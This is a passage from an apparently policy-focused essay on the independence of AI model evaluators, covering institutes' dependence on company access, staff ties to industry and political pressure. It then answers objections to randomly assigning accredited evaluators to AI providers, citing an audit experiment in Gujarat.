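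Not every publicly funded institute has the means to run its own tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, but there is no record that it or Canada's institute ran a model in any of the three. The published reports don't show whether either wanted to.

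Even the best-equipped institutes depend on the companies for access. In August 2024, the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. An institute that publishes a damaging report may therefore worry, as METR might, about losing access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues found that the British institute published more about its methods and findings than other government evaluators, but still a limited amount. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether concern about access had softened a finding.

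The institutes also recruit from the industry. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led alignment research at OpenAI. Both had skills the institutes badly needed. As public employers, the institutes can require staff to sell shares and not work on former employers' models, but they cannot easily stop a tester from hoping for a better-paid job at an AI company later.

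Governments also have reasons to want AI companies to succeed. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services, while its institute was testing both companies' models. In June that year the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the American institute's name and made the institute the industry's main point of contact in the government. None of this shows that either institute changed a result. But a minister who wants a company to build data centres has a reason to prefer a report that raises little alarm, and an institute that relies on the minister for its budget may be aware of that preference.

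A legal right to test models would reduce the institutes' dependence on the companies. A budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish would give them some protection from ministers. Having an institute and an independent private evaluator test the same model would also help, because the two would be under different pressures.

### Objections to assigned evaluators

Random assignment works badly if there are few firms to draw from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only five firms could test a model for biological risks and two worked for Orrin, only three would be left in the draw, and Orrin could try to win over all of them in advance. The fund could attract more firms by paying well. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than the researchers could use, probably because it paid near the top of the market. Brundage and colleagues also suggest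 training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and don't work for an AI company. Both measures would take time, so a regulator might begin by choosing evaluators itself and introduce a draw for each kind of risk once there were enough firms.

AI providers could reasonably object to giving an evaluator they did not choose access to an unreleased model, since a stolen model could be worth billions. Evaluators could instead test models without taking possession of them. Raji and colleagues point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition systems through a special interface while the companies run the models themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues mention similar interfaces for researchers, as well as work on the company's own premises. These arrangements protect the model but let the company watch and restrict the evaluator. The accreditation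 body could check each firm's security in advance, and the regulator could decide any remaining objections, so that Orrin could not use security to veto a demanding tester.

The cost of evaluation is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but the cost figure left out some of what plants spent to pollute less. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, because nobody knows how much harm better evaluations would prevent. With a levy based on revenue, a start-up would at least pay less than Google.

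Assigned evaluation could also delay releases. An evaluator that had never seen Orrin's systems might need weeks to learn them, and a provider racing its competitors would resent the delay. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client is complicated to learn. An evaluator assigned to Orrin for two years could study each model during development and be ready to test the final version. Its testers would also get to know Orrin's staff well, so the regulator would need to replace some of them during that time. A time limit on the report would stop the evaluator from holding up a release indefinitely, but it could reward Orrin for handing over the model late. The limit should start only when the evaluator has full access.

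The regulator might be captured. If the AI Office chose every evaluator, evaluators would have a reason to please the Office, which might want a reassuring report about a European company or a damning one about a provider it was already investigating. Random assignment helps here too, because officials can't reward a firm they don't get to choose. Officials could still influence the accreditation rules, the fees and the choice of which evaluations to repeat. Brundage and colleagues suggest an oversight board whose members are appointed and removed by several governments, with money from several sources and many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for one government to take control than it was at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. But governments that disagree about AI could leave seats empty for months, and the board could not discipline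 anyone without a quorum.
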